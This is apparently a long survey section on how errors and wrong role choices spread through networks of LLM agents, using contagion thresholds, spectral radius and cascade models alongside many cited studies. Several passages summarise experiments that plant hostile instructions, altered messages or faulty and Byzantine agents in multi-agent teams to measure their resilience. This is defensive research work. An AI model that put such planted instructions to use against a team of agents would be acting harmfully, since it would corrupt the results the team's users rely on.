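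If firm instructions act like a bias, they should shift the curve sideways without changing its steepness. An agent with no bias is equally likely to build or test when its neighbors are evenly split. With a bias of 0.5 toward building, it should be equally likely to do either only when three quarters of its neighbors are testing. Telling the agent that it is a tester should shift the curve by a similar amount the other way. The researchers could then start a whole team in the wrong jobs and see whether it recovers when the measured bias is above the critical value. They should repeat the test late in a long conversation, when the instruction's effect may have faded.

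## How the number of links affects the spread of an error

In the models so far, an agent either copies one neighbor or weighs all its neighbors together. An error could also spread more like an infection, where each link to an affected agent has its own chance of passing the error on. Adding links can then keep an error spreading when it would otherwise have died out. But links also bring information that helps agents avoid errors, so a team can also have too few links.

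### When a small error grows

*From Spark to Fire* describes the spread of a false claim with two numbers. The transmission probability is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given neighbor in one round, and the correction rate is the chance that the agent drops it in that round. These numbers can also describe how a wrong job choice spreads if each link transmits it independently of the others.

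With a transmission probability of 0.1, an agent has a 10% chance of picking up the error from one affected neighbor, 19% from two and 27% from three. While the error is rare, few agents have more than one affected neighbor, so simply adding the chances is accurate enough. If x is an agent's probability of having the error, then

next x = (1 − correction rate) × x + transmission probability × (sum of the neighbors' x)

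Summing the neighbors' numbers over and over is also how we found the spectral radius. After a few rounds, each sum is on average about the spectral radius times the previous value, so each round multiplies the error by

1 − correction rate + transmission probability × spectral radius

The error grows if this is above 1, which means that

**transmission probability × spectral radius > correction rate**

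Suppose the team of 12 has a transmission probability of 0.1 and a correction rate of 0.3. In the ring, each agent has 2 links, and multiplying the transmission probability by the number of links gives 0.2. This is 0.1 below the correction rate, so the error shrinks by about 10% a round. In the complete network, each agent has 11 links and the product is 1.1, so the error at first grows by 80% a round. Dividing each product by the correction rate gives a growth ratio of 0.67 for the ring and 3.67 for the complete network. When all agents have the same number of links, this ratio is roughly how many neighbors an agent passes the error to before dropping it.

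An error below the threshold can still spread a little. In the ring, one seed leads to up to two further adoptions on average (0.67 + 0.67² + …). An error above the threshold can die out by chance, and in the complete network this happens early in roughly one run in six. In the other runs, the error typically affects seven or eight of the 12 agents at a time.

These figures assume that the seed can drop the error. A fixed agent never drops it, so it keeps passing the error on even in a network below the threshold. In the ring, each of the fixed agent's two neighbors would have the error at least a quarter of the time.

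### Measurements on teams of agents

*From Spark to Fire* estimated the two numbers by giving one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. It fitted the model to the average of 20 trials on each network.

| Network of five agents | Transmission probability | Correction rate | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
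| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Complete | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model fit the observed curves closely, but this is a weak test of the growth condition because agents had no reason to drop a harmless codeword. Correction rates were therefore close to zero, which puts almost any network with loops far above the threshold. The one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0, so the condition predicts no growth, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses a related measure mainly to tell networks with loops from those without. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses the spectral radius as a boundary for the spread of unsupported claims.

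The researchers then tested a more realistic error in six software frameworks for building agent teams. The first agent began with a plausible but outdated notice about where some data had moved. In five of the frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. The teams had only three or four agents each, and the error spread even when one of them was a reviewer.

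Reviewers may have failed because they had no way to check the notice. A reviewer that can run a program is more likely to catch a bug than to notice that a database has moved. Similarly, an agent can recognize a surplus of testers only if it knows how many the team needs.

The infection rate also depended on where the error began. In LangGraph's star network, the rate was 100% when the error began with the supervisor and 9.7% when it began with a worker. In CrewAI's star network, the corresponding rates were 100% and 15.9%.

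To counter the spread of errors, the researchers added software that splits messages into separate claims, traces where each came from, and blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs on average.

A single transmission probability for a whole team leaves out differences between agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measured how each agent responds to an error. They ran teams with and without the error, compared each agent's inputs and outputs, and combined the responses in the order the agents exchanged messages. This method also works for a one-way chain, because it tracks the error over a limited number of steps rather than testing whether it would grow forever.

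Their predictions of how strongly an error would affect the team's output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the effects directly. The tests covered question answering with three Qwen models and six ways of organizing a team. They measured changes in content, not in the agents' jobs.

### Enough links to compare evidence, few enough to contain errors

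Removing all links between agents would stop errors from spreading, but agents need links to check their answers against one another. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* examines when a network can have enough links for this checking without letting an error grow.

In the paper's model, each agent has one piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question and receives another from each neighbor. Each piece has the same chance of being right, and errors are independent. The agent follows the majority and tosses a coin if there is a tie. If each piece is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 links, which give it 17 pieces including its own, to be right at least 90% of the time.

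A single link doesn't improve an agent's accuracy. If its own evidence and its neighbor's agree, the agent would have given the same answer alone, and if they disagree, it chooses at random. In general, accuracy rises only with every second link, while every link gives an error another way to spread.

For the spread of errors, the growth ratio is

chance of adopting after exposure × exposures per link × spectral radius

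The middle term is the average number of times an agent exposes a given neighbor to the error before dropping it. In a network with two-way links, the spectral radius can't be smaller than the fewest links any agent has. So if every agent needs at least 16 links, the spectral radius is at least 16, and it is exactly 16 when every agent has 16. Giving some agents more links raises the risk without helping the agents that have the fewest.

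The paper's example has 32 agents and 0.12 exposures per link:

| Chance of adopting after exposure | Growth ratio with 16 links each | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

Once the chance of adopting reaches about 52%, no network can meet both requirements. The team then has to accept lower accuracy or make errors harder to pass on, for example by having agents check claims before repeating them.

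The team of 12 has the same problem. At the transmission probability of 0.1 and correction rate of 0.3 used above, the growth ratio reaches 1 when each agent has three links. If each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, an agent with two links is right 78% of the time. It would need eight links to reach 90%, which would raise the growth ratio to 2.67.

This calculation probably overstates the benefit of links, because agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes. If their evidence is strongly correlated, even a complete network might not reach 90%. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), three Qwen3-8B agents were most accurate in a complete network (73%, compared with 67% in a ring and 69% in a star). Five agents were least accurate in a complete network (52%, compared with 58% in a ring and 57% in a star).

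Other evidence suggests that links carry both useful and harmful information. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received wrong answers to questions they had gotten right, and right answers to questions they had gotten wrong. Both kinds of answer had more influence in networks with many links than in networks with few. However, the questions were chosen separately for each network, so the networks weren't tested on the same set of questions.

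### Simulated outbreaks and a test with six agents

Networks don't suddenly go from safe to unsafe at the growth threshold. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* reports 21,000 simulated runs with 32 agents, each with 8 to 30 links. A run counted as an outbreak if at least seven agents passed on the error.

When agents had a one-third chance of adopting, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent (a growth ratio of 0.64) and 19.6% with 30 links (a ratio of 1.2). When the chance was two-thirds, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%. So teams above the threshold often have no outbreak, although outbreaks occasionally occur below it.

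The researchers also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3, on 36 invented questions with two possible answers. One agent started with a false answer. The others each had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and any wrong report from a neighbor had a stated reliability of 0.80. Each agent decided once, when the error first reached it.

| Links per agent | Neighbors that adopted the error directly from the seed | Share of the other five agents eventually reached |
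|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33% |

The first column of results is an average over all 36 questions. The second covers 12 questions for which the researchers let the error run its full course.

The increase in direct adoptions follows almost entirely from the design, so it is not strong evidence that links spread errors. The model followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 0.80, so on average a third of the neighbors adopted the error, regardless of the number of links. The three averages in the table are exactly a third of two, four and five neighbors.

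The design also explains why increasing the links from four to five didn't spread the error to more agents. With four links, the error had already reached every agent whose private source was weaker than the false report. In the ring, agents with better sources sometimes stood between the error and a vulnerable agent. The experiment confirms what happens if each link carries the same risk, but it can't show whether the risk is the same when agents weigh their neighbors' reports for themselves. Agents also saw only the neighbors that had the wrong answer, so no neighbor could correct them.

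### When each sender has a fixed budget

Adding links increases the growth ratio only if the new links don't weaken the old ones. Suppose instead that each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* proves that the growth ratio is then the same for every network, provided all agents are equally likely to adopt the error and each has at least one neighbor to send it to.

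For example, a budget of 0.2 per round gives the ring of 12 a transmission probability of 0.1 per link, and the complete network about 0.018. With a correction rate of 0.3, both have a growth ratio of 0.67. A sender in the complete network reaches more agents but influences each one less, so its total influence is the same.

The idea comes from the study of epidemics. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (Gómez, Arenas and colleagues, 2009) compares infected individuals that contact all their neighbors in each step with those that contact only one. When they contact all their neighbors, the threshold for spreading depends on the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. When they contact only one, the disease spreads if the transmission probability exceeds the recovery rate, whatever the network's structure.

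The model also covers cases in between. Suppose an agent sends three messages a round, each to a random neighbor and possibly to the same one more than once. It reaches an average of 1.75 different neighbors in the ring and about 2.74 in the complete network. With a transmission probability of 0.1 per neighbor reached and a correction rate of 0.3, the growth ratio is 0.58 in the ring and 0.91 in the complete network. More links still raise the risk, but far less than when agents contact every neighbor.

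Push copying works like the fixed budget because an agent recruits only one neighbor per turn. The same mathematics applies to pull copying, where the limit is on the agent that reads. This fits the earlier result that a single error is equally likely to take over a ring or a complete network.

The number of links can still affect how far and how fast an error spreads. In the simulations with a fixed budget and a growth ratio of 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak varied from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the number of links. In naming games, where agents meet one partner at a time, Passaro and colleagues found that QwQ-32B agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree when each had four possible partners as when any two agents could meet.

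### Agents that read every neighbor's status

A fixed sender budget suits agents that write a limited number of direct messages, but not agents that share a status board, where an agent that posts "testing" once can influence 11 readers as easily as two. However, a reader with 11 neighbors may pay less attention to each, which would also weaken the links. The right assumption depends on how readers respond as they gain neighbors.

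In the codeword experiment, the fitted transmission probability was 0.92 in the one-way chain, where agents read at most one neighbor, and 0.37 in the complete network, where they read four. This suggests that influence per link falls as agents read more neighbors, although the networks differed in other ways and each fit used only a few data points. The extra links more than made up for the drop, since four links at 0.37 add up to 1.48, compared with 0.92 for a single link in the chain.

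Baumann and Starnini provide a better test because they varied only the number of accounts an agent followed. With 20 accounts, about six or seven had to support a post before the agent was more likely than not to share it. With 152, between 12 and 18 had to, depending on the post. If only the share of supporters mattered, the number needed would have risen further, to between 43 and 52. If each supporter had its own fixed chance of persuading the agent, the number would not have risen at all.

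The pattern was different when an agent followed only two or three accounts and just one supported the post:

| Post | Chance of sharing with one supporter out of two | Chance with one out of three |
|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" | 100% | 82% |
| "The police should be defunded" | 69% | 23% |
| "Migration must be limited" | 41% | 20% |
| "Migration must be stopped" | 4% | 2% |

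For the police post, a lone supporter read by two such agents would persuade 1.4 of them on average. A lone supporter read by three agents that each follow three accounts would persuade only 0.7, because the extra reader doesn't make up for the supporter's weaker influence on each agent. For the gun post, the average rises from 2 to about 2.5. An extra link can therefore increase or reduce the initial spread of an error, depending on how strongly agents respond to a single example.

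Baumann and Starnini also ran full simulations with 1,000 agents. On random networks, three of the posts needed fewer initial supporters to spread widely when agents had an average of five links instead of two. The gun post needed more initial supporters, about 6% of agents instead of 3%. Agents with more links also had more chances to share, because they decided again whenever another neighbor shared the post.

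Assuming that each link passes on an error independently also gives the wrong shape of response. Under that assumption, the first affected neighbor adds the most risk and each further one adds less. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told agents how many of ten peers had accepted a claim and found an S-shaped response. The first few peers often made little difference, and then the chance of adoption rose steeply. For a plausible claim, it took three expert peers to reach a 50% chance of adoption, but more than nine unreliable ones.

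With such a response, a single error may die out even where the growth condition predicts it will spread, while several errors close together may spread faster than predicted. The correction rate also varies. In simulated groups of 30, false beliefs persisted after the researchers removed the permanent believers that had helped establish them, because agents rarely abandoned a belief that most of their neighbors shared. These results come from two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B, so stronger models may respond differently.

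For agents that read a status board, the evidence fits neither a fixed chance per link nor a fixed budget.

### From false claims to wrong jobs

These studies track claims, posts and codewords, which an agent can pick up without giving anything up, but an agent that becomes a tester has to stop building. The right job can also spread along the same links as the wrong one, so adding links may help both spread.

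*May the Best Meme Win!* (Sahneh and Scoglio, 2013) models two contagions that an agent can't have at the same time. The agent has to drop one before it can pick up the other. The stronger the established contagion is, the harder it is for a new one to survive.

Suppose role A spreads through the complete network of 12 with a transmission probability of 0.1, and agents leave it at a rate of 0.3. In the long run, about 73% of agents hold A at any time, so about three of an agent's 11 neighbors are free. If role B spreads and fades at the same rates, its growth ratio is 0.1 × 3 / 0.3 = 1, compared with 3.67 in a team where nobody holds a role yet.

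The formula in Sahneh and Scoglio implies that when both roles spread along the same links and A is established, B can survive only if its ratio of transmission to correction is higher than A's. This condition doesn't depend on the number of links, because extra links help both roles equally. Real agents may switch jobs without becoming free first, but the model shows why applying a growth threshold for claims to jobs could exaggerate the risk from links.

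A balance between roles that exclude each other is also fragile in the three-job team. In the model, two roles that spread along the same links can't coexist in the long run if one is even slightly stronger. They can coexist if they spread along different links and the best-connected agents for one role are not the best-connected for the other. Showing builders mainly other builders' work, and testers mainly other testers' work, might therefore help preserve both jobs, though nobody seems to have tested this with language-model agents.

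The benefit of links also changes in the three-job team, where following the majority makes a surplus worse. More links can still help an agent by showing it how many agents hold each job. An agent in the complete network can count all the testers, but an agent in the ring sees only three of the 12 jobs, including its own, so it can't tell whether the team has four testers or five.

A surplus of testers also becomes easier to notice as it grows, so the correction rate for jobs might rise as the error spreads, whereas for beliefs it tends to fall. But faster correction alone may not stop the spread. With a transmission probability of 0.1, the complete network would stay above the growth threshold even if every misassigned agent returned to its proper job after one round, because 0.1 × 11 is more than 1. For the error to die out, seeing all 12 jobs would have to make agents less likely to copy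 a wrong one.

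## Which network shapes dampen an error under which copying rule

No network shape is safest under every copying rule. If agents switch jobs once a set share of their neighbors has switched, an error can spread around an entire ring but does not spread in a complete network. The ring is safer than the complete network if each link has its own chance of passing the error on. Three networks of 12 agents are enough to show this.

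### One seed in three networks

In the two-role team, every agent holds role A except one seed in role B. The agents can form a ring, a complete network or three groups of four. In the grouped network, all the members of a group see one another, and a single link joins each pair of groups. Each group has two connectors, each with three links inside the group and one outside, and two inner agents, each with only the three inside links. Suppose the seed is an inner agent.

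Under threshold copying with a threshold of 0.3, an agent moves to B once at least 30% of its neighbors are there. Assume that the seed and any agents that move to B stay there.

- **Ring:** Each neighbor of the seed sees two agents, one of them in B. That is 50%, so both neighbors switch. The next agents along face the same choice, and the error travels around the ring until all 12 agents are in B.
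- **Three groups:** The other inner agent sees one B among three neighbors (33%) and switches. The connectors see one among four (25%) and stay in A for now. Once the inner agent has switched, they see two among four (50%) and follow. The whole group is then in B, but each agent across an outside link still sees only one B among four neighbors. The error stops at four agents.
- **Complete network:** Every agent sees one B among 11 neighbors (9%), so nobody joins the seed.

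When each link passes the error on independently, early growth depends on the spectral radius. This is 2 for the ring and 11 for the complete network. For the grouped network, let x be an inner agent's number and y a connector's. An inner agent's neighbors are one inner agent and two connectors, while a connector's are two inner agents and two connectors, one of them in another group. If λ is the spectral radius, then

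λx = x + 2y and λy = 2x + 2y

Eliminating x and y gives λ² − 3λ − 2 = 0, so λ = (3 + √17)/2, or about 3.56. With the earlier transmission probability of 0.1 and correction rate of 0.3, the error shrinks in the ring, grows slowly at first in the groups, and grows fast in the complete network.

| Copying rule and measure | Ring | Three groups | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.3: agents that end up in B | 12 | 4 | 1 |
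| Majority-following, β = 2, fixed seed: extra switches to B in the first round | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Random pull copying: chance that B takes over | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Link by link: growth ratio | 0.67 | 1.19 | 3.67 |

The networks rank in the same order under majority-following as under threshold copying, because one deviant is a larger share of what an agent sees when it has few neighbors. The network's shape hardly matters under random copying. The network of three groups never ranks last, which is a modest reason to choose it when a designer doesn't know how the agents copy.

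### Other thresholds and more than one error

The grouped network stops the error at four agents only within a narrow range of thresholds:

| Threshold | Ring | Three groups | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Above 9%, up to 25% | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Above 25%, up to 33% | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Above 33%, up to 50% | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single seed never does more harm in the complete network than in the other two networks, but several seeds can. At a threshold of 0.3, three seeds in the complete network cause no other agent to switch, because they make up only 3 of each agent's 11 neighbors (27%). A fourth seed raises this share to 36%, and everyone switches. When four seeds are placed at random in the grouped network, the error reaches all 12 agents only if every group has at least one seed, which happens 58% of the time. Otherwise, at least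 one group stays in A.

These results also depend on agents responding to the share of their neighbors that have switched, rather than the number. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) contrasts the two rules. Using the share makes sense if neighbors that haven't switched discourage an agent from switching, and using the number makes sense if they have no influence.

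Suppose two neighboring agents hold B, and others join as soon as they see two agents in B, however many they see in A. In the ring, no other agent sees both, so the error stays at two agents. In the grouped network, if the two are in the same group, the error spreads through that group and stops at four. In the complete network, it spreads to all 12. Counting neighbors instead of measuring their share reverses the order of the three networks. The model that Baumann and Starnini tested fell somewhere between the counting rule and the share rule.

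### When a network has a weak path through it

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) explains why both very sparse and very dense networks can resist an error under threshold copying. An agent is vulnerable if a single neighbor can make it switch, which requires at most 1/threshold links. At a threshold of 0.3, agents with up to three links are vulnerable. One error can spread very widely only if vulnerable agents form a connected group that spans much of the network. Such a group can't form if the network has too few links, or if most agents have too many links to be vulnerable.

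In a large random network, this depends on where a link leads. The chance of arriving at an agent with k links is proportional to k, and the agent then has k − 1 other links along which to pass the error. A large cascade is possible if

sum of k(k − 1) × (share of agents with k links) > average number of links

where the sum covers only vulnerable agents. With too few links, the network breaks into separate pieces. With too many, most agents aren't vulnerable.

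In networks where any two agents are equally likely to be linked, a threshold of 0.25 allows large cascades when agents average between about 1.1 and 3.9 links. At a threshold of 0.3, large cascades can't occur at any average. An error can still spread around a whole ring at 0.3 because every agent there has exactly two links. In a random network, agents with four or more links interrupt its spread. A designer therefore can't judge whether a team is safe just from knowing that its agents average two links.

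In Watts's simulations of 10,000 agents, large cascades also occurred over nearly the range the formula predicts. Near the upper end of that range, most errors stayed small but a few spread very widely, so a long record of harmless errors would be poor evidence of safety. Well-connected agents were much more likely than others to start a large cascade in sparse networks, but not in dense ones.

The network was less vulnerable to cascades when agents differed in their number of links, but more vulnerable when they differed in their thresholds, because easily persuaded agents can start a cascade that later reaches the others. A team that mixes models with different tendencies to conform might therefore be more vulnerable than one whose agents all have the average threshold.

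### Groups that keep an error out

The results in all three networks follow from a condition Morris set out in 2000. A group's cohesion is the smallest share of links that any member has inside the group. If this share is more than 1 minus the threshold, an error that starts outside can't enter. The first member to switch would need enough outside neighbors in B to meet the threshold, and no member has that many outside neighbors.

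At a threshold of 0.3, a group keeps the error out if every member has more than 70% of its links inside the group. The connectors in the grouped network have three of their four links inside, or 75%, so the error doesn't enter their groups. In the complete network, each of the 11 agents other than the seed has 10 of its 11 links to the others, or 91%, so the error doesn't spread there either. In the ring, the agents at the ends of any unbroken stretch have only half their links inside it, so the error gets through.

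Conversely, when an error stops spreading, the agents still in A must form one or more such groups, because otherwise another of them would switch. A designer who knows the threshold can therefore look for protective groups before running the team.

Cohesion matters even more in the three-job version. If the builders, testers and reviewers each form their own group, no agent sees more than 25% of its neighbors in any job but its own, so all three jobs are stable at a threshold of 0.3. The complete network, which best resisted an error in the two-role version, can't hold the right mix of three jobs. A builder there sees four testers and four reviewers among its 11 neighbors, or 36% in each job, which is enough to make it leave building even though no agent has made a mistake.

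But a group can't protect its job from a mistake by one of its own members. If one builder switches to testing and stays there, the other three builders follow. The error reaches only four of the 12 agents, but it leaves the team with eight testers, four reviewers and no builders. Placing a fixed builder in the group would keep at least one agent building.

### Long links and wide bridges

Centola and Macy call a contagion complex if an agent needs contact with at least two sources before it adopts a behavior. They say people wait for a second source for several reasons, including the drawbacks of acting early and doubts about a single report. AI agents may also wait for a second source before changing jobs, since they have to abandon their current work.

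Their main example is a ring in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and switches once two of its four neighbors have switched. The spread starts from one agent and its four neighbors, all of which have switched. To reach another neighborhood, it needs a bridge of three links. Two go to the same agent, which then switches, and the third goes to one of that agent's neighbors, which now has two switched neighbors and switches too. In general, if an agent needs *a* switched neighbors before it switches, the bridge needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links.

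A long link across the ring helps something spread if one contact is enough, but it can't by itself carry a complex contagion, which needs contact with more than one source. Moving local links to distant agents can even stop a complex contagion by removing the connections it needs to spread around the ring. In the 12-agent team, only one link joins each pair of groups, so an error that needs two sources can't spread between them.

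Long links are less safe if agents sometimes switch below their threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long links then speed up the spread. Language models choose partly at random, so they probably switch below their threshold too. With β = 2 and no bias, an agent in A that sees one B among four neighbors moves to B on 12% of its turns. Once a whole group is in B, two agents outside it each have this 12% chance of switching in every round.

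Simulations based on language models give conflicting results on whether adoption spreads further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbors tend to be linked to one another. Banerjee and Moghaddas used the S-shaped response they had measured to compare networks with the same average number of links. Near the point where spread was just possible, cascades reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks, significantly more than in random ones. This result fits Centola and Macy's theory, because agents almost never adopted without reinforcement from others and almost always adopted with it.

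In *Bias Cascade* (2026), 16 simulated participants had four contacts each, and two of the 16 started as adopters of a product. In one run, seven of the other 14 adopted it in the random network and four did in the clustered one. In both networks, half of the participants who heard about the product adopted it, but all 14 heard about it in the random network and only eight did in the clustered one. Across five runs, the product spread further in the clustered network once, less far three times and equally far once. These agents seem closer to link-by-link copying, although five runs are very few.

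The effect of clustering depends on the network. In a ring where each agent has several links, neighborhoods overlap, so an error can spread across wide bridges. Separate groups joined by single links have equally dense neighborhoods but narrow bridges. A measure of how many of an agent's neighbors are linked to each other can't distinguish these two networks.

### Networks for ignoring a faulty neighbor

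Agents could instead ignore a few of their neighbors. In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues studied this for agents that hold numbers, such as temperature estimates. To guard against up to F faulty neighbors, each agent drops up to F of the values above its own and up to F of those below it, then averages the remaining values with its own.

This works only if honest agents still receive enough information after dropping those values. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside that set. A (2F + 1)-robust network guarantees that the honest agents reach agreement even if each has F faulty neighbors. For this guarantee to cover one faulty neighbor per agent, the network has to be 3-robust.

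The complete network of 12 is 6-robust, because the smaller of any two separate sets has at most six members, each with at least six neighbors outside the set. It can therefore tolerate two faulty agents. The ring and the three groups are only 1-robust. In the grouped network, for example, no agent has more than one neighbor outside its group. If two groups hold different estimates, the connectors discard each other's values as suspicious, so the groups may never agree.

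Agents can't average their neighbors' jobs, but they can ignore a different job if only one neighbor holds it. Under this rule, no agent in any of the three networks would copy a single compromised agent. The rule would also keep agents from copying a lone agent that had correctly noticed a shortage of builders.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) poses a similar problem for language models, in which reliable, faulty and adversarial agents answer questions together on a fixed network. An agent has more to judge in a written answer than in a number, because it can check the reasoning before discarding a neighbor's view.

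### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

Experiments on team structure usually introduce an error into the work and measure the team's final result, so they show which structures let a faulty agent do damage but not how roles spread.

In an early comparison, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems, either by rewriting its instructions or by altering its messages. The systems had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

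| Structure | How agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that also exchange messages | 5.5 points |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages in both directions | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

The researchers suggest that hierarchies did best because the higher-level agent saw several answers to the same question and could reject a bad one. This is closer to following the majority than to copying a single neighbor, and it fits the table's result that one deviant matters less when an agent sees more neighbors. Linear teams passed on a single version of the work, so they more closely resemble one-way networks, where everyone depends on the source.

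The ranking may depend heavily on which systems were tested. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, the task in which faulty agents caused the largest drop (22.6 points). Both hierarchical systems also did mathematics, translation and text evaluation, where the drops were between 4.7 and 9.9 points. One flat system had only two agents, so it is a weak test of a network.

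The faulty agent was also never at the top of a hierarchy. It was a debater in one system and a solver in the other, and a judge or critic produced the final result. *From Spark to Fire* found that errors spread much further from a supervisor than from a worker, so a faulty judge could easily have changed the ranking.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives nearly the opposite result. When messages contained faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The flat teams' advantage came mainly when agents handed over evidence, because one branch carried the evidence the task needed. When the fault was in the original request, the structures differed by no more than half a percentage point. The faults were in messages, so the result reflects whether good information could still get through, which no row of the table measures.

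In *ResMAS* (2026), teams generally became more resilient as they gained agents and links, and a hierarchical team did better than a centralized one with the same prompts. The benefit of more links is expected if agents compare many answers, but not if they pass on whatever any neighbor tells them.

Some comparisons change the team's decision rule along with its network. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), five agents vote in the fully connected and mesh networks, but one designated agent decides in the star, chain and cycle. Even if no agent influenced another, one biased agent could settle the result in the star if it were the designated one, but winning a vote would take three. A fair comparison would use the same decision rule in every network.

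### Dense and sparse teams

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a team of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers started with every agent linked and removed links at random until only a chain remained. Messages traveled only from earlier agents to later ones.

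For 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's answer changed. The effect was up to 19% smaller in the chain than in the full network. They then gave one agent the right answer to each of 500 questions that the team had gotten wrong. This helped 10.5% more in the full network. Teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate.

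The measure divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, which lowers the measured effect in dense networks. The difference in how often the team accepted the wrong answer was therefore probably larger than 19%. This fits the link-by-link row of the table, since an agent with more readers had more ways to influence the result. However, the agents' copying rule is unknown, and an agent that read five answers could also have compared them.

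In later tests with GPT-4o on six sets of problems, random networks averaged 85.3% accuracy, chains 84.5%, trees 83.4% and complete networks 82.2%. But when Shen and colleagues planted hostile instructions in one agent, accuracy in chains and trees fell by as much as 11.8%. The earlier finding that chains resist errors could still hold despite this drop. The tests used different models, and the earlier one combined the effects of corrupting each agent in turn, which can hide a chain's heavy dependence on one position.

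*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* had teams of seven agents judge whether 448 claims from a fact-checking site were true. Under a rule the researchers imposed, each agent's support for an answer was an average of its own view and its neighbors' views, with more weight for confident agents, and the agent chose the answer with at least half the support. This is threshold copying with a cut-off of 0.5, except that the agent also counts its own view.

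The agent's own weight, α, was the same in every network, and each neighbor had a weight of 1 − α. With α = 0.75 and equal confidence, an agent in a ring keeps its answer even if both neighbors disagree, because they supply only 0.5 of the total weight of 1.25. In the complete network, five of its six neighbors can overrule it. Extra links therefore reduce an agent's independence even at the same α.

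Teams with more links agreed sooner and were usually more accurate. With GPT-4o and α = 0.75, accuracy rose from 79% in a ring to 85% in a complete network, and the time to agreement fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. When agents responded to their neighbors' text without imposed weights, accuracy still rose with more links, from about 70% to 75% across three models. Most agents could judge a claim correctly by themselves, so copying the majority usually helped, which fits the majority-following row. But dense teams with low self-reliance made more confident errors.

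The same experiments tested a hub connected to outer agents, half running on GPT-4o and half on the weaker GPT-3.5. The hub was right 82% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 77% when it ran on GPT-3.5. Strong outer agents therefore didn't fully make up for a weak hub, as one would expect when every answer passes through it. The hub also agreed more often with outer agents that ran on its own model.

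Network type had much less effect in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026). In 2,560 runs, 48 agents judged medical statements over ten rounds after seeing how many of their neighbors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. The networks were either random or "small-world", with mostly local links and a few long ones. In teams that included models trained in different specialties and had randomly assigned role labels, the share of agents holding the most common view rose by 0.19 in random networks and 0.17 in small-world ones. Adding the specialist models had a much larger effect than changing the network.

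The agents seem to have tended to keep their current views but also followed the majority to some extent. A model using each agent's current belief and the mix of beliefs across the whole population reproduced the level of agreement with at least 91% fidelity. Replacing the population's mix with that of the agent's neighbors made the model slightly worse. The experiment had no planted error, and both kinds of network could carry opinions across the team, so it doesn't test the large differences in the table. The agents' "roles" were also only labels, such as "chemist", that they couldn't copy.

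### The cost of dampening

A network that slows an error can also slow a correction. Suppose all 12 agents are in the wrong role, and one moves to the right role and stays there. At a threshold of 0.3, the correction reaches all 12 agents in the ring, four in the groups and only the first agent in the complete network. These numbers are the same as for the error because agents copy right and wrong roles by the same rule.

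Delaying agreement can still be worthwhile. In *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, Zomer and De Domenico (2026) had language-model agents search together for the best value of a mathematical function. The agents made better individual decisions than the simple particles in a standard search method, but tended to agree too soon on a poor solution. Changing the network reduced this problem but usually slowed the search. In his newsletter *Complexity Thoughts*, De Domenico adds that cooperating agents found the best solution more reliably than isolated ones only if their network preserved enough diversity.

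These agents were trying to improve a score, so they were closer to copying what succeeded than to copying whichever job was common. The table doesn't cover that rule, but a role-copying team could face a similar problem. If agents settle on a division of work before anyone has explored the task, a network that spreads choices quickly leaves them little time to find a better division.

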